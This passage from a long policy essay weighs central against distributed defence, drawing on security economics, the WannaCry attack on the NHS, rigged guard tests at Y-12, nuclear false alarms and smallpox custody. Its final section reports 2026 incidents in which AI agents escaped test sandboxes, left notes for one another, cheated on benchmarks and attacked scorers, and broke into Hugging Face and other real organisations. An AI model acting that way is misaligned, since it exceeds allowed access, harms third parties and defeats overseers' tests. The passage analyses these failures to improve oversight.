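Now suppose that nobody outside the company can read the source code, so an attacker needs λ times as long to find each fault. If the testers could not read the code either, their t hours of testing were equivalent to only t/λ hours with the code, and they left more faults behind. Someone who could read the code would then meet failures at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. The attacker, who is λ times slower, meets them at K/t, the same rate as before.

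If K is 1, for example, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a fault that remains after 10,000 hours of testing with the source code. If λ is 5, the same amount of testing without the code is as effective as 2,000 hours with it. An attacker with the code would then need about 2,000 hours to find a fault, while one without it would need 10,000.

An AI tool that makes faults easier for everybody to find has the same effect as publishing the code. If a system has many independent faults, and people find them at random and fix them immediately, such a tool would favour neither attackers nor defenders in the long run. The assumption that faults are fixed immediately already grants most of what the fourth premise claims, so this result cannot be used to support that premise.

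Anderson then listed reasons why the tie might not hold in practice. One is the delay in applying fixes. When he wrote, most network attacks used flaws that had already been published and patched. Another is that an attacker needs to find only one fault. Suppose a system has a million faults, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every thousand hours, so an attacker finds a fault in about that time. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about a thousand faults, with only a 0.1 per cent chance that they include the one the attacker found.

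The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that if flaws are this numerous and unrelated, patching one barely protects those who install the patch, while announcing the flaw makes everybody else an easy target. Publishing lessons might then do more harm than good, a conclusion Anderson called disturbing. Other researchers thought that companies should publish flaws sooner. Whether publishing helps depends partly on whether flaws are related. If they are, programmers who learn to avoid one common type of mistake can prevent many flaws at once, so the lesson is worth much more than a single patch.

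Publishing one flaw can also help attackers find related ones. For about twenty years, few people outside the payment industry examined the processors that protect cash machine codes. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Before 2000, those processors had the kind of good record a central facility might have.

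Other items on Anderson's list concern motives. Companies hurry products to market and add new code, which brings new faults. Testers paid by a vendor are often worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders. If security depends on everybody's combined effort, each organisation does too little because it can rely on the others. Larger firms also gain more from sharing information than smaller organisations do, such as a clinic with one technician.

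### Tools that find flaws automatically

The tie broke in the defenders' favour with the free automated tools that Kapoor and Narayanan describe in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. These tools include fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Defenders paid for most of the tools' development. They also had deeper access to the programs, so Anderson's λ was lower for them than for the attackers.

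The defenders in this example, however, are mostly software developers. A developer who finds a flaw before release can fix it once for every copy sold afterwards, but a hospital that bought an earlier copy has to wait for a patch and then install it. The example is therefore good evidence that defenders can find and fix flaws first, but little evidence about whether patches are installed in time, which is where the health service failed in 2017.

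Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect schools, hospitals and power grids to catch up by themselves. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted tests of those organisations' defences, and rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. They concede that many agencies would have to cooperate, which the American federal government is not known for doing well.

Large organisations have this problem too. Of the 34 NHS trusts that WannaCry infected, 23 employed more people than the median trust. Some trusts told the National Audit Office that mergers had left them running many versions of Windows.

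### AI on both sides

In October 2026, somebody using AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, and the analysis took one person a week instead of the months a team would have needed. A cloud company detected an attempt to use the flaws four days before the patch came out. The next reported attempts came within 19 minutes of the flaws becoming public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026).

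In another case, an attacker used AI to work from a security notice about PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that the attacker started four days after the notice and broke into his first victim in under four hours. Investigators eventually counted 395 victim organisations in 48 countries. Ordinary defences still helped, since he gained full control of the network at only 12 of them and a firewall stopped at least one attempt.

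AI has so far played a smaller role in broader data than in these individual cases. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in attacks through known flaws more to slow patching than to AI. Kutscher wrote that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI. But both studies cover 2025, and attackers' tools have improved since.

The evidence on repair is less encouraging. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes more reported flaws than maintainers can fix, and it attributes the closure of some programmes that paid for such reports to this backlog. When AI agents attacked a Dutch security institute in September 2026, it took 19 minutes to detect them, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain the attack. Software had sped up detection, but response and containment still had to wait for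 people.

A simple model shows why the relative speeds matter. Suppose that half the organisations would patch a flaw within P days, and that attackers would reach half of them within A days if nobody patched. If both sides work at a steady pace, the share that attackers reach first is

P / (P + A).

With invented values of 30 days for P and 60 for A, attackers reach a third of the organisations before they patch. If AI halves both, the share stays at a third, much as in Anderson's result. But if AI cuts A to six days and P only to 15, the share rises to 71 per cent. So far, A seems to be falling while P is not. AI might write patches faster, but hospitals will still take time to test and approve them unless they let software install them automatically.

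If automatic installation lets one supplier change the machines in a thousand hospitals overnight, an attacker who takes over that supplier can change them too. The hospitals would then share a single point of failure, which distributed defence is supposed to avoid.

### Adapting before the next failure

Defenders can prepare without waiting for an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing what the capability is or who has it, and divides the measures into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less worthwhile, for example by prosecuting it. Defence makes harmful use less likely to succeed, as a software patch does. Remedy limits the damage after harmful use succeeds, as when a hospital keeps operating with paper records.

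The ability to respond to an attack matters most when fixes arrive late, and the health service had neglected this too. The health department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally. During WannaCry, many trusts could not receive email from national bodies, and staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and measure whether it worked. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. The cycle stalls when the people who must act do not know what works, when institutions lack money or skill, or when countries fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act on the harm from smoking after people understood it. In July 2016, two reviews warned of cyber attacks on the health service, but the department did not publish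 its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

AI developers can correct a model for every user at once as long as it runs only on their own computers. Once they release its weights, they cannot recall the copies, and small teams can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Fixes to the model's own faults then never reach the attackers' copies, so the only corrections that help are those made by potential targets, such as hospitals and banks.

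Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers release powerful models in stages, and that defenders use the best models to find and patch flaws before equally capable ones become widely available. The length of this head start over attackers would matter less than how many organisations installed the patches, since 59 days were not enough for the health service. Somebody would also have to restrict access to the model during that time, so distributed defence would begin with a period of central control.

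## Can a central regime test failures it has never had?

A guardian that gives defenders a head start by keeping a model from everyone else may never have had a theft to learn from. The fifth premise of the argument from learning is that this guardian cannot learn from tests what the thousand organisations learn from real intrusions.

### Substitutes for failure

Near misses are the closest substitute for actual failures, because real attackers and real faults cause them. The NRC's calculations for the storm at Duane Arnold show how much an investigator can learn from a near miss. But a facility has to wait for one and then notice it, and a well-run site will have few.

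A facility can run exercises whenever it chooses, hiring people to break in and watching how far they get. By the rule of three, after thirty years without a theft the risk could still be as high as about 10 per cent a year. Suppose the facility also runs twelve mock attacks a year for ten years, and its guards stop all 120. An attack then has at most about a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding. If real attackers come once in ten years on average, the yearly risk is at most about 0.25 per cent, a fortieth of the earlier figure.

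That works only if the mock attackers are as able and as varied as the real ones, and if the guards do not know what is coming. A hired burglar will not spend ten years earning his colleagues' trust, or threaten an engineer's family. Stopping 120 burglars who all try the fence is no evidence that the facility would stop an engineer acting under threat.

Fault injection means breaking parts of a working system on purpose. Engineers at Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off some of the company's servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to fix any service that fails. The company's engineers therefore have to build services that survive the loss of a server. The failures can also expose connections between parts that nobody had documented. Netflix can do this because it has thousands of interchangeable servers and losing one has little effect on customers.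 A facility could unplug a camera and time the repair, but it could not leave the vault open overnight to see whether anyone enters.

People also inject only the faults they think of and dare to try. In October 2021, a command that Facebook's engineers issued during routine maintenance disconnected the company's data centres from one another and took its services down for about six hours. Facebook had for years run drills that took whole data centres offline, but it had never simulated losing the network that connected them.

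Analysts can use probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of modelling behind the NRC's figures for meltdowns, to study combinations of failures that have never occurred, but only if somebody has listed them.

In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, the risk analyst Woody Epstein distinguishes three kinds of unexampled event. Some are challenges that nobody had imagined. Others are combinations of familiar events that suddenly produce a state nobody recognises, as at Three Mile Island. The rest are events that analysts imagined but set aside because they seemed too improbable and had never happened. For example, an organisation that decides to tolerate risks below one in a million stops considering disasters it judges less likely than that.

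Epstein took part of his argument from Herb Hecht, who worked with him on a 1991 assessment of the software for the space shuttle's main engines. Hecht noticed that in well-tested programs, where the ordinary faults are already gone, code that seldom runs fails more often than code that runs all the time, and its failures are more severe. Epstein thinks the same is true of a well-run chemical plant or nuclear site. A problem there is more likely than elsewhere to become severe, and staff trained to follow procedures will have no procedure for it.

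More encouragingly for testers, Hecht found that all the software that failed when three rare conditions coincided also failed, perhaps less severely, when two did, and three-quarters of what failed under two failed under one. If a facility can list fifty rare conditions, there are 19,600 ways to combine three of them but only 1,225 ways to combine two. If its faults behaved like Hecht's, trying every pair would expose all the faults that triples would, with a sixteenth as many tests. That is a large assumption, because his data came from software and a facility also relies on the judgement of its guards. The list would also have to include the conditions that cause failures.

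Epstein, who calls his essay personal and opinionated, has little faith in the numbers that nuclear risk assessments produce. He values the work of building the model, because people who have questioned its assumptions and played out strange scenarios may improvise better when one occurs. He wants a second group of staff to do this alongside those who follow the rules, but says he does not know whether the two groups can coexist.

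### Mock attacks at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons, is about as close to the imagined facility as a real place can be. Its guards rehearse against mock attackers, and both sides wear laser equipment that registers hits. Live tests cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each, so planners run computer simulations first and check a few of them in the field.

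On 26 June 2003, the site ran four such scenarios. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and called in investigators. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), from the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the day before the test, two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks.

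The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target and whether there would be a diversion. Guards had taken the batteries out of their laser gear or smeared the sensors with mud or Vaseline so that hits would not register. A guard would also follow the mock attackers as they toured the buildings beforehand. The investigators found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it, and the two employees whom witnesses accused denied it.

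The guards worked for a private contractor, Wackenhut, which also helped to plan the tests, and the Energy Department based part of the company's fee on its performance. This gave the guards a strong reason to win, although the site learns most when they lose. Y-12 had already learned from the simulations, at no risk to anybody, that two kinds of attack would probably succeed. The rigged exercise then produced four victories for the guards, which contradicted that warning. The cheating was exposed because somebody had written down a forecast before the test and noticed that the result did not match it.

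Tests by outsiders seem to have gone differently. *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test*, an article by the campaign group POGO, cites unnamed officials who said the guards could not adequately resist a mock attack run by an inspection team from the department's headquarters. In 2005, Congress's auditors at GAO found that the department did not track which guards took part in these exercises. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that some guards at Oak Ridge had signed for refresher training they had not received.

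Then came a real intrusion. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They defaced it and beat on its outer wall with a hammer. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) reconstructs the response:

- A fixed camera covering the place where they entered had been out of service for about six months.
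- Another camera did show them cutting through the barriers, but the officer operating it did not notice.
- A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards who heard the hammering assumed that it was maintenance workers.
- The first officer to arrive did not notice the intruders until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

Y-12 was spending about $150 million a year on security. Reports since at least 2010 had described its systems as working well, but the quarterly ones relied on the contractors' self-assessments. A department review in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it had examined only the alarms, which did go off. Officials knew from daily reports that security equipment was broken, but they had given cameras a priority that allowed repairs to wait, and they had not assessed the combined effect of the outages on the site's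 security.

Nobody stole any uranium, so this was a bounded failure, and it led to changes. Within 24 hours, officials had reclassified the cameras as critical equipment and begun repairs, although one repaired camera broke again within days. Builders started adding barriers around the building, and the department threatened to end the operating contract.

The department also ordered a thorough inspection, including a written test of the guards' knowledge. On the night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a guard's patrol car. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), supervisors had already passed the questions and answers around the guard force. Inspectors had sent the questions to the contractors they were testing because federal officials at the site lacked the knowledge to check them. The guards' supervisors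 said that nobody had meant to cheat. The investigators doubted this and wrote that harm was averted "by mere happenstance". Oak Ridge Today reported that the company later lost its contract to guard Y-12.

An unannounced tester with bolt cutters could have shown how much the broken camera mattered and how inattentive the officers were, for far less than the intrusion cost. Even at $85,000 each, twelve live tests a year would have cost about $1 million, under 1 per cent of the 2012 security budget. Y-12 could have afforded these tests, but it lacked testers who gained nothing from a good result.

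### The false warning of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces. Missile crews went on their highest alert, and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Ten fighters launched, and the flying command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him.

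The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, on a false alarm he had heard about from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide rang Brzezinski to report 250 incoming missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide rang a third time to say that no other warning system had detected an attack.

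The story is second-hand, and its figures do not match the 1,400 on the screens. Sources also disagree about the timing. According to a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellites had not confirmed any missiles.

NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated missiles somehow got into the live warning display and came close to convincing people that a nuclear war had begun. Newspapers incorrectly reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault.

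NORAD made sure that training tapes could not run on the main system again. Seven months later, on 3 and 6 June 1980, its computers showed incoming missiles anyway. Routine messages that normally gave the number of launches as 000 began to show 2s in place of some zeros, and the Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines, but this time NORAD launched no fighters and the flying command post stayed on the ground, so people had learned something about how to react. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, and he relied on the people reading the data to stop it from going further.

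Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought this was too optimistic. He began *The Limits of Safety* (1993) believing that a serious nuclear accident in the United States was very unlikely, but the archives changed his mind. He found, for example, that in October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Officials in 1979 therefore had a precedent, but few people knew of it.

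Sagan used the book to test two theories. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, had argued that some accidents are unavoidable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that did much better than Perrow's theory suggests. According to UNESP's lecture slides on the book, nuclear weapons were a hard case for Perrow's theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation, leaders cared intensely about preventing one, and the forces were disciplined and isolated from society.

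Sagan nevertheless sided with Perrow, and in some respects went further. UNESP's *Limites da Segurança* lists four reasons for his pessimism: the dark side of discipline, conflicts of interest, constraints on learning, and the difficulty of measuring safety. He argued that defence officials preferred to blame a chip or a careless technician because they would have been responsible for a faulty design. He also thought the false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

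*The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts that the Berkeley group was reluctant to accept Wildavsky's argument for learning by trial and error. In some organisations a single error could finish the whole industry, so they have to be reliable without learning that way. The researchers spent years at an air traffic control system, a Californian electricity company and two aircraft carriers, and were impressed by how persistently these organisations doubted that their own procedures were good enough.

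La Porte answered Sagan in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He and his colleagues had not claimed that good organisation makes accidents impossible. Rochlin had always worried that the label "high reliability" suggested an absolute standard, when the group meant a continual effort, and he would have preferred "reliability-seeking". Even Sagan, in a passage that *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes, granted that the school did not naively believe that people are perfectly rational. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) thought that the two camps had talked past each other and confused reliability with safety. For example, a guard who follows a bad rule every time is reliable but does not make the site safer.

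The group chose organisations that were already performing well, so its work cannot show that their habits caused the good record. Those organisations also get constant practice. A carrier's crew lands aircraft day after day and can learn from a sloppy landing before the next one. Missile crews have never fought a nuclear war, and a facility guarding a model's weights may never face its most capable thief. For the rarest failures, Sagan's account seems the better guide. Still, independent sensors stopped every false alarm, and the forces reacted more calmly in 1980 than in 1979.

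Nuclear forces also learned from accidents with the bombs themselves. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The Air Force then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, and the Pentagon lowered the acceptable chance of a crash causing a nuclear explosion to one in a million.

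Secrecy restricts who can learn from near misses. In November 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet commanders feared that it was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". Researchers spent twelve years requesting the board's report, which became public only in 2015, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* (2025) reports that the State Department later removed 15 pages about the exercise from its official history without telling anyone. Such secrecy does more damage under a central regime, where a hidden near miss may be the only one in a decade,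 than among hospitals, where a hidden intrusion is one lesson in fifty that year.

### What nobody declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The agency does not hold the dangerous capability itself, but a central control regime for AI would need similar inspectors. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel and found nothing missing.

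They were right, but Iraq was building a bomb anyway. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, the site they had been visiting. The old system compared a government's declarations with the material at the declared sites, so it was poorly suited to finding undeclared ones. Clean inspections did not measure the risk of a secret weapons programme, just as BP's injury rate before Texas City did not measure the risk of a major accident.

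Iraq had not finished a bomb, so the failure was limited, and the IAEA learned from it. In 1997 its members agreed on the Additional Protocol, a new model agreement. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can go to more places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium. The IAEA first tried the new methods with governments that volunteered. Those trials could show that a swab picks up uranium, but not how a government with something to hide would respond.

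North Korea had already shown the limits of detection. In 1992, the IAEA's samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When inspectors asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. About 140 countries apply it. Iran applied it for some years but stopped in 2021.

A small failure persuaded the world to centralise laboratory stocks of the smallpox virus. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. The following summer Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a laboratory that kept the virus at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through a duct, but a court found the case against the university unproven, and the route has never been established for certain. Another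 photographer at the same medical school had caught a mild form of smallpox in 1966, but nobody learned from it.

Dozens of laboratories held the virus in the 1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already trying to reduce the number, and Parker's death made its case much stronger. By 1984, only two official collections remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, which left fewer places from which the virus could escape.

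In July 2014, a scientist clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health found six vials of smallpox from around the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. For thirty years, the official count had been two collections, and it had been wrong. Nobody had hidden the vials, and they had done no harm, but no drill at the two official laboratories could have found them. A regime that tried to collect every copy of a dangerous AI model would face the same problem, and it would be harder to solve because copies of a model are easier to hide and can be made in minutes.

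### Rehearsing theft and rehearsing abuse

Unlike the invented facility, all of these regimes had a record of bounded failures, and people corrected something after each one. The regimes could also make corrections faster than the thousand organisations can. Y-12 began repairing its cameras within a day, while some English hospitals still lacked the Windows patch after 59 days.

The way these failures came to light is less reassuring. Protesters exposed the broken camera at Y-12, a war exposed Iraq's programme, and a clear-out turned up the vials. The regimes' routine checks had missed all three, and had produced good reports in the first two cases. The corrections were also closely tailored to the last failure. NORAD kept its training tapes away from the live system, but a chip caused the next alarm. Central regimes do learn, but from few events, and often only when an outsider forces them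 to.

For theft, honest exercises can fill much of that gap. A facility that holds a dangerous model can store a dummy file the way it stores the real weights, hire several teams to steal it, and pay them more if they succeed. The teams can bribe a willing guard, send in a fake job applicant or attack the software that checks passes. A hired thief can take most of the steps in a real theft, and the exercise can end before anyone is hurt. Premise 5 is therefore largely false for theft, provided that the testers do not report to the people they test.

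Capture and abuse are hard to test for because the person who would have to order the test, or act on its result, may be the one who has failed. In capture, somebody gains control of the authority itself, as when a faction takes over the agency. In abuse, those who lawfully hold the capability use it for forbidden ends, such as breaking into an opposition party's computers.

One of the two smallpox collections was in the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that the country had produced the virus by the ton as a weapon. If so, one of the custodians was misusing the virus that the WHO had entrusted to it. Better security in Moscow would not have prevented this, and inspectors could not have staged an exercise without the help of the government they needed to test.

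American missile crews practise checking that a launch order is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for that work, asked how he could know that an authentic order came from a sane president. The drills did not cover that kind of failure. His superiors treated the question as a fault in him, and the Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him.

Some parts of an abuse of power can be rehearsed. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, a caller posing as an unfamiliar doctor told hospital nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to comply when an observer stopped them. Subordinates' willingness to refuse is one defence against abuse, and an inspector who answers to a parliament could test it in a similar way, by sending the facility's staff an improper order and counting how many refuse.

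Such a test may overstate how willing staff are to refuse a real order, because those who suspect an exercise lose nothing by refusing, while someone who refuses a real director may lose his job, as Hering did. The test also doesn't measure the director's intentions. A faction that controls the parliament as well can remove the inspector. Governments have partial remedies, such as courts, a free press, protection for whistleblowers, and custodians in rival countries who watch one another. All of them depend on people outside the regime who can find out what it is doing and are strong enough to object, and fewer such people remain as the regime concentrates power.

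This does not rescue the fifth premise as an advocate of distributed defence might hope. Nobody learns how a central authority becomes corrupt from fifty intrusions into hospitals and banks. A bank's director can abuse a dangerous model too, but the police and the regulator are outside the bank. Distributed defence has the advantage here because it has no single authority to capture, which was Buterin's reason for preferring it. It would keep that advantage even if nobody learned anything from failures.

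Suppose that theft accounts for forty of the facility's average of fifty units of harm a year, and capture or abuse for the other ten. If honest exercises halve the risk of theft, the facility's average harm falls to thirty units, and the thousand organisations would have to cut their intrusions from fifty a year to below thirty to do better. If theft instead accounts for ten units and capture or abuse for forty, the same exercises reduce the facility's harm only to 45.

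## What have the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 taught, and to whom?

AI developers already run something like the invented facility. They keep their newest models inside the company, and before releasing one they test how much damage it could do, with some of its safeguards switched off so that the results show its full ability. In 2026, several models got out of such tests while working as agents, which pursue a task on their own for hours and use a computer much as a person would. Some broke into other organisations' systems. These failures were bounded because the developers could stop the models and look for the cause, so we can use them to check the argument from learning against AI itself.

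### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its computers, ran their own code there and downloaded four private collections of software. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and most of the activity came from a research model it never meant to release.

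The warnings had begun two months earlier. In its technical report on the intrusion, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to 8 May, when an agent without internet access was given a training task that depended on online files. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. Within a week, agents in separate test environments were leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June an alarm went off. The staff on call traced it to a cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

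On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the server, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were on the internet again by a different route.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By early July, agents had escaped, worked together and used other people's exposed passwords. The only step left was to break into an outside company. The earlier events were therefore as good a precursor as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, and OpenAI had 46 days between 26 May and the first break-in to act on them.

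Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data were affected. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so while investigating the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

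OpenAI concluded that the agents had been trying to cheat by finding the answers online. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI's staff closed one route in July, but its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by probing their surroundings, and so for finding other routes. OpenAI also found that agents probed more as training went on.

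OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have stopped them.

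Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July, which left out most of the missed warnings. A reader commenting on a copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access that the NTSB has after an air crash.

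### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the search. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

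In each case, Anthropic had told a model to break into a fictional target in an exercise that was meant to be closed, but the outside firm that built it had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the target's, copied user data and deleted records. Another published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. A third broke into other people's accounts and stopped after working out that they were real.

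The first search covered about 141,000 records. In August, before METR's investigation began, staff collecting records for METR found a batch that the search had skipped, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The first search found three incidents involving six test runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the records. The rate is low mostly because the tests seldom put a model in that kind of situation. When Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful package, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic had no warning from its earlier tests because none was a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. Anthropic was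 cautious about these figures because models may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, meaning somebody had left a connection open. After weeks of analysis, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had continued the task despite the harm it could do. If the company had stopped at its first explanation, it would have closed the connection without addressing the models' behaviour.

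The most useful evidence about causes came from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that reviewers or monitors had flagged because models could cheat in them. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. So cheating on a programming exercise and attacking a company can share a cause, as the second premise of the argument from learning requires. The attacks were simulated, and Anthropic benefits from showing that its usual training is better. But OpenAI's finding about unsolved tasks supports the same conclusion, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that every task has a solution.

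### What outsiders found first

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about twenty edits in ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials already knew about the posts and had chosen not to disclose them, as The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after others had disclosed it.

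In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public information through a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it in September. Around the same time, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had probed data providers' websites for weaknesses during routine work (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*).

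Other developers have had similar incidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

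The table lists the main cases in the order in which they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When it became public | What changed | Similar failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | September | Much wider search of old records | Three more, from April |
| Three Claude models breach real organisations | From April | Anthropic, in a search begun on 23 July | 30 July | Outside cyber tests paused, new rules for test partners | One in a British test, reported on 4 August |
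| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | OpenAI staff, before outsiders published it | 4 September | Rules for reporting misbehaviour | Notes on OpenAI's internal server, May to July |
| OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI, by September | September | OpenAI's wider pause followed | Probing of other websites |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, on 20 July | 16 July | Model shut down, monitoring widened | 20 September |
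| OpenAI agent gets out during training | 20 September | OpenAI, within minutes | By 25 September | Wider pause of the most capable models | Unauthorised spending by an agent, reported in October |

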